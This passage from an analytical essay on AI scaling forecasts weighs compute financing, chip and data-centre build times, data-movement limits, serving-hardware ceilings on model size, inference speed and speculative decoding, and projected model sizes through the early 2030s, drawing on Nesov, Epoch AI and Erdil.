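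The larger risk is paying for all the other capacity, which companies have to order before they know what customers will buy. Tom's Hardware estimates that five of Anthropic's largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity, more than twice Anthropic's annualized second-quarter revenue of about $46 billion. But Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that first-half revenue rose about 14-fold, to $16.3 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that growth slowed in the third quarter and that the company has $131 billion on hand. A lack of money is therefore unlikely to stop the 2028 run, which will use capacity that companies are already paying for or have under contract.

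For later years, Epoch AI argues that construction times will slow the growth of compute. Investors won't pay for a thousandfold increase at once, because nobody knows the returns. They pay for one step, wait for the resulting models to earn money, and then decide on the next. Each step takes longer than the last because it requires bigger projects:

| Compute investment by one developer | What the developer needs | Time |
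|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented GPUs | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Purchased GPUs | About half a year |
| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new leading-edge chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of waiting. OpenAI's annual compute spending had grown 2.2-fold by mid-2025, a trend that would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer waits would delay that cluster until about 2035. This argument applies to a company's whole stock of chips, so training runs could grow faster than the stock for another year or two by using a larger share of it.

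Investors have since moved faster than this argument suggests. OpenAI's president testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025, and Anthropic signed its contracts before seeing what each earlier increase would earn. Epoch AI itself noted that developers can shorten the waits, as xAI did when it built its first Colossus site in 122 days. It also noted that each tenfold increase might add as little as four months. But building data centers faster does not speed up the construction of chip factories, so the argument is stronger for the models of 2030 and 2031 than for those of 2028.

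### Slower growth after 2028

In 2025, Nesov calculated that the computing power of the largest training systems was growing about 3.55-fold per year, measured from the 24,000 A100s used for GPT-4 to the site OpenAI planned for 2026 in Abilene. Chips provided about 1.4 times as much computing power per dollar each year, and higher spending accounted for the rest. If that trend continued, one training system would cost about $140 billion in 2028, which he thought barely possible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought companies could not pay unless AI had become far more capable.

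If spending stopped growing, compute would grow only as fast as chips improved. After discussion with a commenter, Nesov settled on compute growth of about 1.55-fold per year, which could come from either 1.1-fold growth in spending and 1.4-fold growth in performance per dollar, or 1.3-fold growth in chip production and 1.2-fold growth in efficiency. Lower profit margins for Nvidia could give a one-time gain, which he estimated at no more than about three years of progress at the slow rate. Another commenter argued that the slowdown could be worse, because chip companies with flat sales would have less to spend on research.

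Epoch AI's newer figures give almost the same rate. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold per year and chip performance per dollar 1.49-fold, which together account for the fivefold growth in compute. If spending stayed flat, compute would grow only about 1.5-fold per year.

The forecast applied only if AI fell short of transformative commercial success. Nesov guessed that a mildly useful product could earn a leading company around $100 billion a year, too little for the budgets he projected for 2030. Anthropic was earning at nearly half that rate by the second quarter of 2026. This makes an abrupt stop in 2028 less likely than it seemed in 2025. In Nesov's newer projection, compute grows 2.2-fold per year from 2028 to 2031.

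Even on that path, one leading company would spend about $550 billion to add 11 gigawatts in 2029, at the SemiAnalysis estimate of about $50 billion per gigawatt that Nesov cites. Two such companies would together spend more than the world's AI capital expenditure in 2026, which Epoch AI expects to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion. Anthropic has so far reserved $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity for 2028 to 2031, which would buy about 4 gigawatts at the average price of its 14.8 gigawatts of contracts. However, companies may sign most contracts for those years later.

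Chip supply sets a similar limit. OpenAI and Anthropic probably had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and they have grown partly by taking a larger share. Epoch AI calculates that if they quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, they will have about 80% of it within five years. After that they can grow only as fast as the chip industry, whose quarterly chip sales, measured in computing power, currently grow 2.5-fold per year.

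If growth fell to 1.55-fold a year immediately after 2028, the largest pretraining run of 2031 would use 7.4 × 10^28 FLOP, a third of Nesov's figure. Under his other assumptions, the model would have about 640 trillion total parameters instead of 1,400 trillion.

### Moving data between more chips

A developer with enough chips may still be unable to use them efficiently in one run. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that chips will spend much more of their time moving data in three-month runs above about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, the size of Nesov's 2028 run.

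To finish a larger run in the same time, the developer has to divide the work among more GPUs, so each one multiplies smaller pieces of the model's matrices. Multiplying two square matrices with d rows takes about 2d³ operations but only about 3d² memory reads and writes. When d halves, the arithmetic falls by a factor of eight and the memory traffic by a factor of four. Below some size, reading the data takes longer than the arithmetic, and the GPU has to wait for data. Using more GPUs also means exchanging more results over the network.

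Faster processors can make this worse. Epoch AI found that the H100 reaches the limit at a smaller training run than the older A100, because its memory and network improved less than its arithmetic. The same may happen with Rubin, since by Nesov's figures its FP8 speed is 3.5 times Blackwell's but its memory bandwidth is only 2.75 times Blackwell's.

At about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, network delay would make a three-month run impossible however many GPUs the developer had. Training consists of successive weight updates, each of which needs the result of the one before. With B tokens per update and 20 training tokens per parameter, a model with N parameters needs 20N/B updates. Each update requires at least four exchanges per layer, so

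N ≤ t_train × B / (80 × n_layer × t_latency)

where t_train is the length of the run, n_layer is the number of layers and t_latency is the delay of one exchange. Epoch AI uses three months, 4 million tokens, 120 layers and 9 microseconds, which gives about 400 trillion parameters. A dense model of that size needs about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, some 90 times Nesov's run for 2031.

In this formula, doubling either the batch or the length of the run doubles the largest possible N and so quadruples the compute at the wall. Both changes also raise the compute at which efficiency starts to fall, because larger batches give each GPU more work between exchanges and a longer run needs fewer GPUs for the same compute. But beyond a certain batch size, extra tokens barely improve each update. Epoch AI cites a 2024 experiment in which the useful batch size grew as 17.75 × D^0.47 tokens, where D is the number of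 training tokens. With batches of that size, efficiency would not fall until about 3 × 10^30 FLOP, well above Nesov's figure for 2031.

DeepSeek-V3 suggests that such batches work. For its 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives a batch size of 27 million tokens, and DeepSeek-AI used about 63 million. But Epoch AI's estimates are for dense models. In a sparse model, each expert processes only part of the batch, so its matrices are smaller and the chips may become inefficient sooner. If efficiency fell by half in 2031, Nesov's run would perform 1.1 × 10^29 FLOP, and the model would have about 830 trillion parameters instead of 1,400 trillion.

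### How much compute would make serving the limit

Because training data is short in 2028, model size grows as compute to the power 0.75. The compute at which a model just fits the serving hardware is therefore

C = 2 × 10^28 × (ceiling / N_2028)^(4/3)

where N_2028 is the number of total parameters that 2 × 10^28 FLOP supports at the chosen sparsity. This is 240 trillion at a sparsity of 30, about 150 trillion at 18 and 75 trillion at 8. The table gives the result in FLOP for each kind of rack. These are calculations from Nesov's rules, not published forecasts. Below each figure, pretraining compute limits the size of the model, and above it serving hardware does.

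| Serving hardware | Ceiling (trillions of parameters) | Sparsity of 8 | Sparsity of 18 | Sparsity of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Rubin | 83 | 2.3 × 10^28 | 9 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^27 |
| Rubin Ultra in Oberon racks | 111 | 3.4 × 10^28 | 1.3 × 10^28 | 7 × 10^27 |
| Kyber, two-die packages | 221 | 8.4 × 10^28 | 3.3 × 10^28 | 1.8 × 10^28 |
| Kyber, four-die packages | 442 | 2.1 × 10^29 | 8.4 × 10^28 | 4.5 × 10^28 |

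Plausible pretraining runs for 2028 range from about 1 × 10^28 to 5 × 10^28 FLOP. The low end corresponds to using a quarter of the capacity Anthropic plans for 2027, and the high end to Nesov's 3 gigawatts with Rubin chips or a run of seven to eight months. Nesov's figure of 2 × 10^28 FLOP is a reasonable middle estimate, though perhaps slightly high for Anthropic.

With ordinary Rubin racks and a sparsity of 30, serving hardware would be the limit across this whole range. Even if Anthropic used only 1.75 gigawatts and trained in BF16, its run would use about 5.5 × 10^27 FLOP, slightly above the crossover. With four-die Kyber racks, pretraining compute would be the limit for all but the largest runs. With the two-die version that Nvidia now appears to plan, the crossover is near the middle of the range, so either limit could come first.

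A company that made up the data shortfall only by repeating text would train a smaller model. At a sparsity of 30, this would raise the crossover to 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP on ordinary Rubin racks and 7.8 × 10^28 FLOP on two-die Kyber racks. Pretraining compute would then be the limit wherever Kyber was available, but ordinary Rubin racks would still be too small for the models produced by most plausible runs.

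In 2031, the first Feynman systems would put the crossover at 2.7 × 10^29 FLOP, assuming a sparsity of 30 and an equal split of the data shortfall. Nesov's run of 2.2 × 10^29 FLOP is just below that, and the slower path of 7.4 × 10^28 is far below. If the optical links between Feynman racks were still missing, the crossover would be only 1.8 × 10^28, and serving hardware would be the limit even on the slower path.

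## How fast models must answer and what else can speed them up

These crossovers all assume that users want 80 tokens per second. If a company has to answer faster, each request can't pass through as many racks, so the serving ceiling falls, but the size that pretraining compute supports doesn't change. The table applies Nesov's rules to other speeds, with three tokens accepted per step and Rubin's revised memory speed. Ceilings are in trillions of FP4 parameters.

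| Tokens per second per request | Ordinary Rubin | Kyber, two-die packages | Kyber, four-die packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 186 | 553 | 1,106 |
| 80 | 83 | 221 | 442 |
| 100 | 62 | 166 | 332 |
| 150 | 21 | 111 | 221 |
| 200 | 21 | 55 | 111 |

Nesov's 240-trillion-parameter model could exceed the cutoff of about 115 tokens per second on four-die Kyber racks, because his rule reserves half of the memory for the KV cache. If the operator let the weights fill 54% of two racks, each request would get about 150 tokens per second. A very small batch would be faster, since there would be almost no cache to read, but the chips would still need about 14 milliseconds to read the weights, which limits the speed to roughly 210 tokens per second. That limit falls to about 105 on two-die Kyber racks and 35 on ordinary Rubin racks. To exceed it, a company would have to get more tokens out of each step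 or have more chips read each layer at once.

### What users pay for speed

According to Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* (2025), 10 tokens per second was fast enough a few years ago, because people read at about that speed. Reasoning models and agents must generate text faster, because they write a lot of it before the user gets a result.

Standard speeds now seem close to the 60 tokens per second that Nesov expects in practice from his target of 80. A guide by Build Fast with AI gives about 61 for Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI's *Ultrafast mode preview* announces a service tier that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second, or up to 14 times the standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54. Both the 61 and the 54 are rough, since the first is secondhand and the second comes from dividing one maximum by another.

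Companies also sell faster versions of the same models. The figures Patel mentioned, 2.5 times the speed for six times the price, matched Anthropic's offer in early 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at $150 per million output tokens in fast mode and $25 in standard mode. Fast mode has since fallen to twice the standard price. *Claude Opus 4.8 Fast Mode* quotes Anthropic's prices for that model as $50 and $25, and Appwrite, a software company, reports that OpenAI also charges double.

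| Service | Speed relative to standard | Price relative to standard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast mode | 2.5 times | 6 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8, fast mode | 2.5 times | 2 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Fast mode | Up to 2.5 times | 2 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | Up to 14 times | Not published |

These prices give some idea of how much customers value speed. In *Inference Economics of Language Models*, the full paper behind the Epoch AI article, Erdil (2025) assumes that a token's value is proportional to its speed raised to the power α. Paying double for 2.5 times the speed is then worthwhile if α is above about 0.76. At the original sixfold price, α had to be above about 2.

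Erdil found that an α of about 3 best matched the speeds and prices of companies serving open models in 2024. With that value, a token at 2.5 times the speed would be worth almost 16 times as much, and hardly anyone would choose the standard tier. But both companies sell the slower service as their standard. The Decoder reports that Anthropic recommends the slower service for long autonomous runs and batch work. Customers who watch a model fix their code probably value speed much more than those who leave it running overnight.

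Fast modes also suggest that these models are well below the serving ceiling. When a model is at the ceiling of a four-rack pipeline, reading its weights takes 80% of each step, so even a nearly empty batch would make it only 25% faster. A company that reaches 2.5 times the speed through smaller batches alone could serve a model about twice as large on the same hardware. But Anthropic's *Fast mode* documentation says only that the mode uses "a faster inference configuration", which could include more speculative decoding or different chips.

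The documentation lists fast mode only for Opus models, not for the more expensive Fable and Mythos. So a company can sell high speed on a medium-sized model and run its largest model at the standard speed. Demand for faster answers need not reduce the maximum model size, although slow rollouts would still make reinforcement learning on the largest models take longer.

### Network delay in Erdil's model

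Erdil's model includes a cost that Nesov's formula leaves out. It divides the time for a decode step into four parts:

- arithmetic;
- reading and writing memory;
- sending data over the network;
- fixed delays, or latency, which occur however little data the chips exchange.

As in Pope's lower bound, Erdil counts only the longer of the arithmetic time and the memory-reading time, then adds the network time. Erdil then searches over batch sizes, numbers of GPUs and ways of dividing the model among them to find the lowest cost at each speed.

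The fixed delays matter because GPUs that share a layer have to exchange results many times per step. Companies usually divide a dense model by tensor parallelism, which gives each GPU a piece of every weight matrix. After each multiplication, the GPUs have to add up their partial results before the next one can start. Erdil counts four such exchanges per layer. If G GPUs share the model and the operator cuts each matrix along both dimensions, about √G of them take part in each exchange. The simplest version of the model is then

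t = 2 × a × (√G − 1) + R / G

R is the time one GPU would need to read all the weights. The other constant, a, is the number of exchanges per step multiplied by the delay between neighbouring GPUs, which Erdil takes as one microsecond. Adding GPUs shortens the reading but lengthens the exchanges, so the model gets slower beyond (R / a)^(2/3) GPUs.

For example, Meta's Llama 3 70B is a dense model with 80 layers, so a is 0.32 milliseconds. One H100 would need 42 milliseconds to read the model's weights in 16-bit format. The fastest group has 26 GPUs, which read the weights in 1.6 milliseconds and spend another 2.6 on exchanges. That allows about 234 tokens per second without speculative decoding.

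For large groups, the shortest possible step is approximately

t ≈ 3 × a^(2/3) × R^(1/3)

R is inversely proportional to memory bandwidth, so speed rises only with the cube root of bandwidth. A larger model is slower because it has more weights to read and usually more layers, which means more exchanges. Erdil assumes that the number of layers grows as the fourth root of the parameter count N, as it roughly did in the dense models of Hoffmann and colleagues. The time per step then grows as N^(1/6) × N^(1/3) = N^(1/2), so speed is inversely proportional to the square root of model size.

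Measurements fit the square-root rule well. In tests that Pope and colleagues published in 2022, Google's PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters needed at least 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. Scaling up from the smallest model, the rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two. Erdil's full model predicts only modest gains from newer chips. It gives Llama 3 70B with 8-bit weights a top speed of 105 tokens per second on Nvidia's V100, 132 on the A100 and 152 on the H100.

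### What doubling the bandwidth buys

If speed is proportional to W^(1/3) / N^(1/2), where W is memory bandwidth and N is the number of parameters, then N can grow only as W^(2/3) if speed is to stay constant. Doubling the bandwidth therefore allows only about 1.6 times as many parameters, compared with at least twice as many under Nesov's rules.

The difference becomes large over several chip generations. A four-die Rubin Ultra package has 7.2 times the bandwidth of a GB200 package, so under Erdil's rule the GB200 ceiling of 27 trillion parameters would rise to about 100 trillion, while Nesov estimates 442 trillion. If Erdil's rule applied, serving hardware would clearly limit the 2028 model even with four-die Kyber racks.

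But the rule describes dense models at their highest possible speed, and the factor of 1.6 comes only from assuming that larger models have more layers. A company can enlarge a sparse model by adding experts without adding layers. The step time then depends only on the ratio of parameters to bandwidth, so doubling the bandwidth doubles the size of model the company can serve. Expert parallelism also requires less communication than tensor parallelism. Once a group has more GPUs than each token has active experts, adding GPUs barely increases the traffic.

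The rule also keeps the network delay fixed while memory bandwidth increases. If the delay halved whenever bandwidth doubled, each doubling would allow even a dense model to be four times as large at the same speed.

Growth in scale-up systems is also missing. Erdil's full model assumes servers of eight GPUs, with longer delays between servers than within them. By its formula, an exchange among 64 GPUs takes about 24 microseconds if they are in eight servers, but about 15 if they are all in one system. Larger systems also connect more GPUs with faster links.

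Nesov's target speed leaves more time for delays than the speeds Erdil calculates. Suppose a model has 100 layers and makes two exchanges per layer. Erdil and Epoch AI give fixed delays of about 7 and 30 microseconds for two of Nvidia's communication protocols on the H100. The 200 exchanges would then take 1.4 to 6 milliseconds, or 4% to 16% of a 37.5-millisecond step. At 200 tokens per second, a step lasts 15 milliseconds, and the exchanges would take 9% to 40% of it.

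Even at 80 tokens per second, delays of this size can force the pipeline to use one fewer rack. Ordinary Rubin racks have no time to spare at the revised memory speed, so even the shorter delay lowers their limit from 83 to 62 trillion parameters. On Kyber racks, the longer delay would lower the limit to 332 trillion with four-die packages and 166 trillion with two-die packages. The 240-trillion-parameter model would still fit on the four-die version but would be well above the limit of the two-die version.

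### Speeds with shorter delays and faster memory

In *Efficient LLM Inference*, Davies, Crago and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) calculated how fast decode could become with much shorter network delays. Their model, LIMINAL, represents a chip by its arithmetic speed, memory capacity, memory bandwidth and connection delays. It calculates the time per step as the longer of the arithmetic and memory-reading times, plus the delays. They applied it to Llama 3 70B and 405B and to DeepSeek-V3, with up to 128 chips sharing each layer.

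Each step produces one token per request, without speculative decoding. The results are upper limits, since the study assumes almost perfect software and counts only 1.5 microseconds for an exchange among more than 16 chips. With HBM3e memory, each chip reads 4 terabytes per second. The highest speeds for a single user with a text of 4,000 tokens are then:

| Chips sharing each layer | Llama 3 405B (tokens per second) | DeepSeek-V3 (tokens per second) |
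|---|---|---|
| 8 | 86 | 52 |
| 32 | 290 | 196 |
| 128 | 776 | 661 |

DeepSeek-V3 runs almost 13 times as fast on 16 times as many chips. This supports the argument that scale-up size matters more than single-chip speed, as long as delays stay very short.

Davies and colleagues also modelled chips with higher memory bandwidth: 18 terabytes per second for HBM4, 30 for memory stacked directly on the processor, and 117 or more for on-chip memory. They report 1,500 to 2,800 tokens per second for these chips, even at 128,000 tokens of context. In their model, quadrupling bandwidth roughly triples speed, while Erdil's cube-root relationship would give a factor of 1.6. Further increases in bandwidth help less because the delays take up a growing share of each step. They conclude that exceeding 10,000 tokens per second would require smaller models, shorter contexts or new algorithms.

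These speeds depend heavily on the assumed delay per exchange. In this performance model, DeepSeek-V3's 61 layers require 183 exchanges per step, which take 0.3 milliseconds in total at 1.5 microseconds each. Reading the weights on 128 chips takes another 1.3 milliseconds. If each exchange took 30 microseconds, the exchanges would take 5.5 milliseconds, and the speed would fall to about 150 tokens per second.

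### Getting more tokens from each step

Speculative decoding spreads both the memory reads and the network delays over several tokens. Under Nesov's rules, halving the number of tokens per step lowers the ceiling on model size as much as doubling the target speed, so the ceiling depends heavily on the threefold gain assumed for speculative decoding.

In the usual version, a small model drafts k tokens. In a single pass, the large model then calculates the probability it would have given each one. If the large model gives a token probability p and the small model gave it q, the software accepts the token with probability p/q, or always if p is larger. It discards everything after the first rejection and draws a replacement for the rejected token from a corrected distribution. The text has exactly the same probabilities as text from the large model alone.

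If every drafted token has the same chance A of acceptance, Erdil's formula for the average number of tokens per step is

(1 − A^k) / (1 − A)

With four drafted tokens and an acceptance rate of 80%, this gives 3.0, matching Nesov's figure. Erdil estimated acceptance rates of 70% to 90% for pairs of Llama models, using the token probabilities that commercial services report.

Drafting also takes time, so the gain in speed is smaller than the number of tokens produced per step suggests. Erdil calculates that, at an acceptance rate of 80%, a company could speed up Llama 3 70B by 66% and double the speed of Llama 3.1 405B at the same cost. The larger model gains more because drafting takes up a smaller share of the time for each step.

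DeepSeek-AI reports that DeepSeek-V3 runs 1.8 times as fast in actual use with speculative decoding. Its built-in multi-token prediction drafts one extra token, which is correct 85% to 90% of the time. Epoch AI says the technique can as much as double speed. Commercial speeds also suggest that it is widely used. One company served Llama 3 70B faster for its price than Erdil's model allows without speculative decoding, even with 8-bit weights.

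Nesov's threefold gain is therefore somewhat higher than these results, though much larger models may be able to reach it. With only a twofold gain, the size limits at 80 tokens per second would be 41 trillion parameters on ordinary Rubin, 111 trillion on two-die Kyber and 221 trillion on four-die Kyber.

Drafting more tokens would raise the maximum speedup but require more arithmetic, because the large model has to process every drafted token, including those it rejects. The extra arithmetic adds little time in a small batch, where the arithmetic units are mostly idle, but it slows every request in a batch large enough to keep them busy. In Erdil's example for Llama 3.1 405B, speculative decoding reduces the best batch size from 80 requests to 26.

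### Smaller caches and smaller weights

Compressing the KV cache mostly helps by letting a system handle more long requests at once. By Davies and colleagues' memory figures, a 128,000-token request takes up about 31 gigabytes in Llama 3 405B and 4 gigabytes in DeepSeek-V3, which compresses its cache. Lengthening requests from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens lowers the highest speed for a single user by only 4% for Llama and less than 1% for DeepSeek-V3. But the total output of a 128-chip system falls about 21-fold for Llama and 13-fold for DeepSeek-V3, because far fewer requests fit in memory.

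Erdil calculates that DeepSeek-V3's compression method quadruples the arithmetic needed for attention during decode. With long texts, arithmetic can then become the limit instead of memory bandwidth.

Sparse attention reads only part of the cache for each new token. Pope told Patel that in some of DeepSeek's published designs, the amount of data read grows with the square root of the text's length. Going from 100,000 to a million tokens would then increase the data read about threefold instead of tenfold. Pope does not know what the closed labs use. If the chips still have to store the whole cache, sparse attention reduces the need for memory bandwidth more than the need for memory capacity.

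Neither method can raise the serving ceiling very far, because under Nesov's rules reading the cache takes only a fifth of the step in a four-rack pipeline. Even if the cache used no memory and took no time to read, the ceiling at 80 tokens per second would be about 100 trillion parameters on ordinary Rubin, 310 trillion on two-die Kyber and 620 trillion on four-die Kyber. A smaller cache could therefore let two-die Kyber serve the 240-trillion-parameter model at that speed, but ordinary Rubin still could not.

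Lower precision would have a larger effect, but Nesov's ceilings already assume four bits per weight. Two-bit weights would double the ceilings if they were accurate enough. But Erdil's simple formula predicts that halving the precision would make a dense model of fixed size run only about 26% faster, because the network delays stay the same. For now the larger risk is that the biggest models need eight bits, which would halve the ceilings.

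### Chips with on-chip memory

Some companies avoid HBM by keeping the weights in SRAM, which is memory on the processor itself. SRAM is much faster than HBM but holds far less. Groq does this with conventional chips, and Cerebras does it with a processor made from an entire silicon wafer. OpenAI's Ultrafast tier runs at 750 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware, which is evidence that the approach works for a commercial model, although OpenAI has not disclosed that model's size.

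SRAM's small capacity is a serious problem for larger models. In the study by Davies and colleagues, the SRAM chip holds half a gigabyte and the wafer-scale processor holds 11 gigabytes. The 2028 model's weights take up 120 terabytes in FP4, so they would fill more than 230,000 of the chips or about 11,000 of the wafers, with no room left for a KV cache. Even if each wafer had four times the memory, the weights alone would fill about 2,700 of them.

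Davies and colleagues calculate that, at ordinary speeds, SRAM and wafer-scale designs are also nearly ten times less cost-effective than designs with larger memory. At the highest speeds, with a small model and short texts, their wafer-scale design produces at least ten times as many tokens per watt as HBM3e chips. The analysis is from Nvidia, which competes with Groq and Cerebras, but the capacity problem does not depend on it.

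On-chip memory therefore suits a fast, expensive tier for models far smaller than Nesov's. OpenAI has been testing Ultrafast with companies in coding, commerce, financial research and customer support. OpenAI says access is limited to selected customers and will expand as capacity grows.

### Spreading experts over many racks

A company could also spread each layer's experts over many racks, so that all the racks read their weights at the same time. Engineers call this wide expert parallelism, and DeepSeek-AI does it across servers with its groups of 320 GPUs.

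Erdil's results show why spreading a model across several servers can be worthwhile. For DeepSeek-V3 on H100s, the best balance of speed and price uses 54 GPUs, or about seven servers, with 247 requests per batch. Assuming speculative decoding, this setup generates 116 tokens per second for each request at a hardware cost of $1.10 per million tokens. Because a larger group of GPUs adds little traffic, Erdil assumes operators will spread the experts until each GPU holds only one.

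Nesov doubts the method would work for models too large for a short pipeline, which he estimates as those with more than about 400 trillion parameters in 2028 and 4,000 trillion in 2031. Each layer would need two exchanges over the slower network between racks, and the delays might make the model too slow or too expensive. He also expects little benefit, because models would by then already have a sparsity of about 30, and adding more experts to the same active parameters would improve them only slightly.

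Nesov's second objection is weaker if Kyber is late. A company with ordinary Rubin racks would then choose between a sparsity of about 8 and one of 30, and he considers going from 8 to 30 equivalent to doubling the pretraining compute. The method would therefore be most valuable in 2028, for a model smaller than those he had in mind.

The time available looks tight but may be enough. The 240-trillion-parameter model needs 12 Rubin racks, which would give each request only about 32 tokens per second if they ran as a pipeline. If all 864 GPUs shared every layer instead, they could read their entire memory in 15 milliseconds, leaving 22.5 milliseconds of each step for the network. With 100 layers and two exchanges per layer, each exchange could take about 110 microseconds.

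That is several times the fixed delay of an exchange within an H100 server. However, if the router spread tokens evenly, eleven twelfths of the data would have to go to another rack, over links about eight times slower than those within a rack. Sending the data could then take longer than the fixed delay. Routing most tokens to experts in nearby racks would reduce this traffic but limit which experts the router could choose.

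DeepSeek-AI has made the method work for a model with 671 billion parameters. The 2028 model would be more than 350 times larger and would need nearly three times as many GPUs in each group. If a company managed this, it could serve the model at 80 tokens per second without Kyber, and pretraining compute would again be the tighter limit.

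## What each answer implies for scaling forecasts to the early 2030s

If companies learn to spread a model's experts over many racks, their largest models can grow as fast as pretraining compute allows. Otherwise, they will need larger scale-up systems before their models can grow further. If customers refuse to pay for more active parameters, models will grow only as fast as arithmetic gets cheaper.

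### Three forecasts of model size

Each row of the table gives the largest model for each year, in trillions of total parameters, if that row's limit were the only one. The lowest figure in a column is the forecast for that year. The figures are calculated from Nesov's rules and estimates, and only the compute row follows a published forecast.

| Limit | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 | What outsiders should see |
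|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving hardware | 83 | 83 to 111 | 221 | 221 | 1,700 | 1,700 | Size jumps when companies install new racks, and developers with TPUs get there first |
| Pretraining compute | 30 to 96 | 240 | 650 | 790 | 1,400 | 2,500 | Size grows every year with gigawatts and slows when they do |
| Cost of use | 16 to 58 | 88 | 130 | 200 | 300 | 440 | Active parameters grow about 1.5-fold a year, and the best model's price per token stays level |

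The serving row assumes that companies have large numbers of two-die Kyber racks in 2029, a year after the reported shipping date. The jump in 2031 comes from Feynman systems of eight linked racks. In *Nvidia*, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) list these systems as NVL1152 among Nvidia's March 2026 announcements. The row assumes they reach wide use two years later than Nesov does.

The compute row uses Nesov's forecast through 2031. It gives a range for 2027 because model size depends on whether developers choose a sparsity of 8 or 30. The 2032 figure assumes that compute keeps growing 2.2-fold a year, the rate Nesov projects after 2028. If compute growth slowed to 1.55-fold a year, the values for 2029 to 2032 would be about 330, 460, 640 and 890.

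The cost row is calculated from the 1.3 trillion active parameters that Nesov assumes for Claude Mythos 5, with a constant price per token and arithmetic that becomes 1.5 times cheaper each year. The parameter count and the constant price are both weak assumptions. If frontier models have only 100 billion active parameters, as Pope guesses, every figure in the row is 13 times too high. At a constant price, cost is the lowest limit from 2029 on. If customers accept three times today's price, every figure triples, and serving hardware becomes the lowest limit from 2028 to 2030.

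The serving and cost rows for 2028 are almost the same, so we would have to look at the active parameters of that year's models, rather than their total size, to tell which limit applied. A company limited by ordinary Rubin racks could still use all its pretraining compute by training a model with about 9 trillion active parameters at a sparsity of 9. A company limited by cost would train one with about 3 trillion active parameters at a sparsity of 30. Input tokens for the model with 9 trillion active parameters would cost close to $40 per million by Nesov's method of estimating prices, compared with $10 for Mythos 5 today. A company could hide part of this difference by accepting a lower margin.

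### Evidence from 2024 to 2026

One forecast based on serving hardware can already be checked. *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* (2025) argued that feasible model size grows with the memory of a scale-up system, and that 2026 models would therefore have ten times as many total parameters as 2024 models. Nesov estimated that pretraining compute alone would have allowed only a 2.4-fold increase, from 4.2 to 10 trillion parameters.

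Li estimates from factual recall that GPT-4o has about 400 billion parameters and GPT-5.5 about 4.7 trillion, a twelvefold increase. That is close to the forecast, but the estimates are rough, and much of the growth they show came before 72-GPU racks were common.

The evidence is mixed for the prediction that developers with TPUs will lead. In *TPUv7*, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) called Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 the two best models of November 2025, and reported that both relied mostly on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips for training and serving. SemiAnalysis also reports that connections between Blackwell GPUs have several times the latency of those between TPU or Trainium chips, though Rubin improves on Blackwell. But the best model isn't necessarily the largest. By Li's estimates, GPT-5.5 is larger than Claude Fable 5, although OpenAI depends much more on Nvidia than Anthropic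 does.

### From model size to effective compute

A model can improve without growing. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* gives the example of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, which both had 70-billion-parameter versions, although Meta used much more compute to train Llama 3. A developer can also make a model larger without improving it much by adding experts that few tokens use.

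Forecasters therefore often use effective compute, which AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines as training compute multiplied by software efficiency. A new method that reaches the same performance with half the compute doubles the effective compute of any run that uses it. The measure is a simplification, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the same group, warns that treating training compute as one number that determines capability is becoming harder to defend.

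Nesov applies the idea to the growth from 10 trillion total parameters in 2026 to 240 trillion in 2028. If developers scaled up the same design with enough data, a model 24 times larger would need 576 (24 squared) times as much compute. Nesov expects only 15 times as much, because greater sparsity and the data shortage account for much of the growth in size. He doubles the 15-fold increase to account for sparsity, then makes a deduction for repeated data, and estimates a 20-fold gain in effective compute. The deduction is a guess, since Nesov says it is unclear how much of the gain remains when data is short.

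From 2028 to 2031, pretraining compute grows only 11-fold, sparsity stays at 30 and so adds nothing, and the data shortfall rises from 4.5-fold to 15-fold. Nesov estimates that the improvement over this period will be about 1.5 times smaller than the previous one on a logarithmic scale. Effective compute would then grow roughly sevenfold over three years instead of two, so annual growth would fall from about 4.5-fold to about twofold, even though total parameters would still grow almost sixfold.

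### Nesov's comparison with existing models

To illustrate a 20-fold increase, Nesov divides the 2026 model's compute by 20, which gives about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of what he thinks OpenAI used for GPT-4o. GPT-4o was probably smaller than the compute-optimal size, so he supposes that it performed about as well as a compute-optimal model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP. He also suspects that OpenAI built GPT-5.1 on the same pretraining run as GPT-4o, and he considers GPT-5.1 about as good as Claude Sonnet 4.5, setting aside differences in post-training.

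From this he infers that the 2028 model may be better than the 2026 model by about as much as Mythos 5 is better than Sonnet 4.5. The 2031 model would be better than the 2028 one by about as much as Mythos 5 is better than the average of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

These comparisons are one person's judgement, and every step in them is uncertain. OpenAI has not disclosed which pretraining run it used for GPT-5.1, nor the size of GPT-4o. Post-training is an even larger problem, because Nesov tries to ignore it but users see its effects in every released model. Better reinforcement learning may account for much of the visible gap between Mythos 5 and Sonnet 4.5, in which case an equal increase in pretraining compute alone would produce a smaller gap.

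### What a serving ceiling would cost in capability

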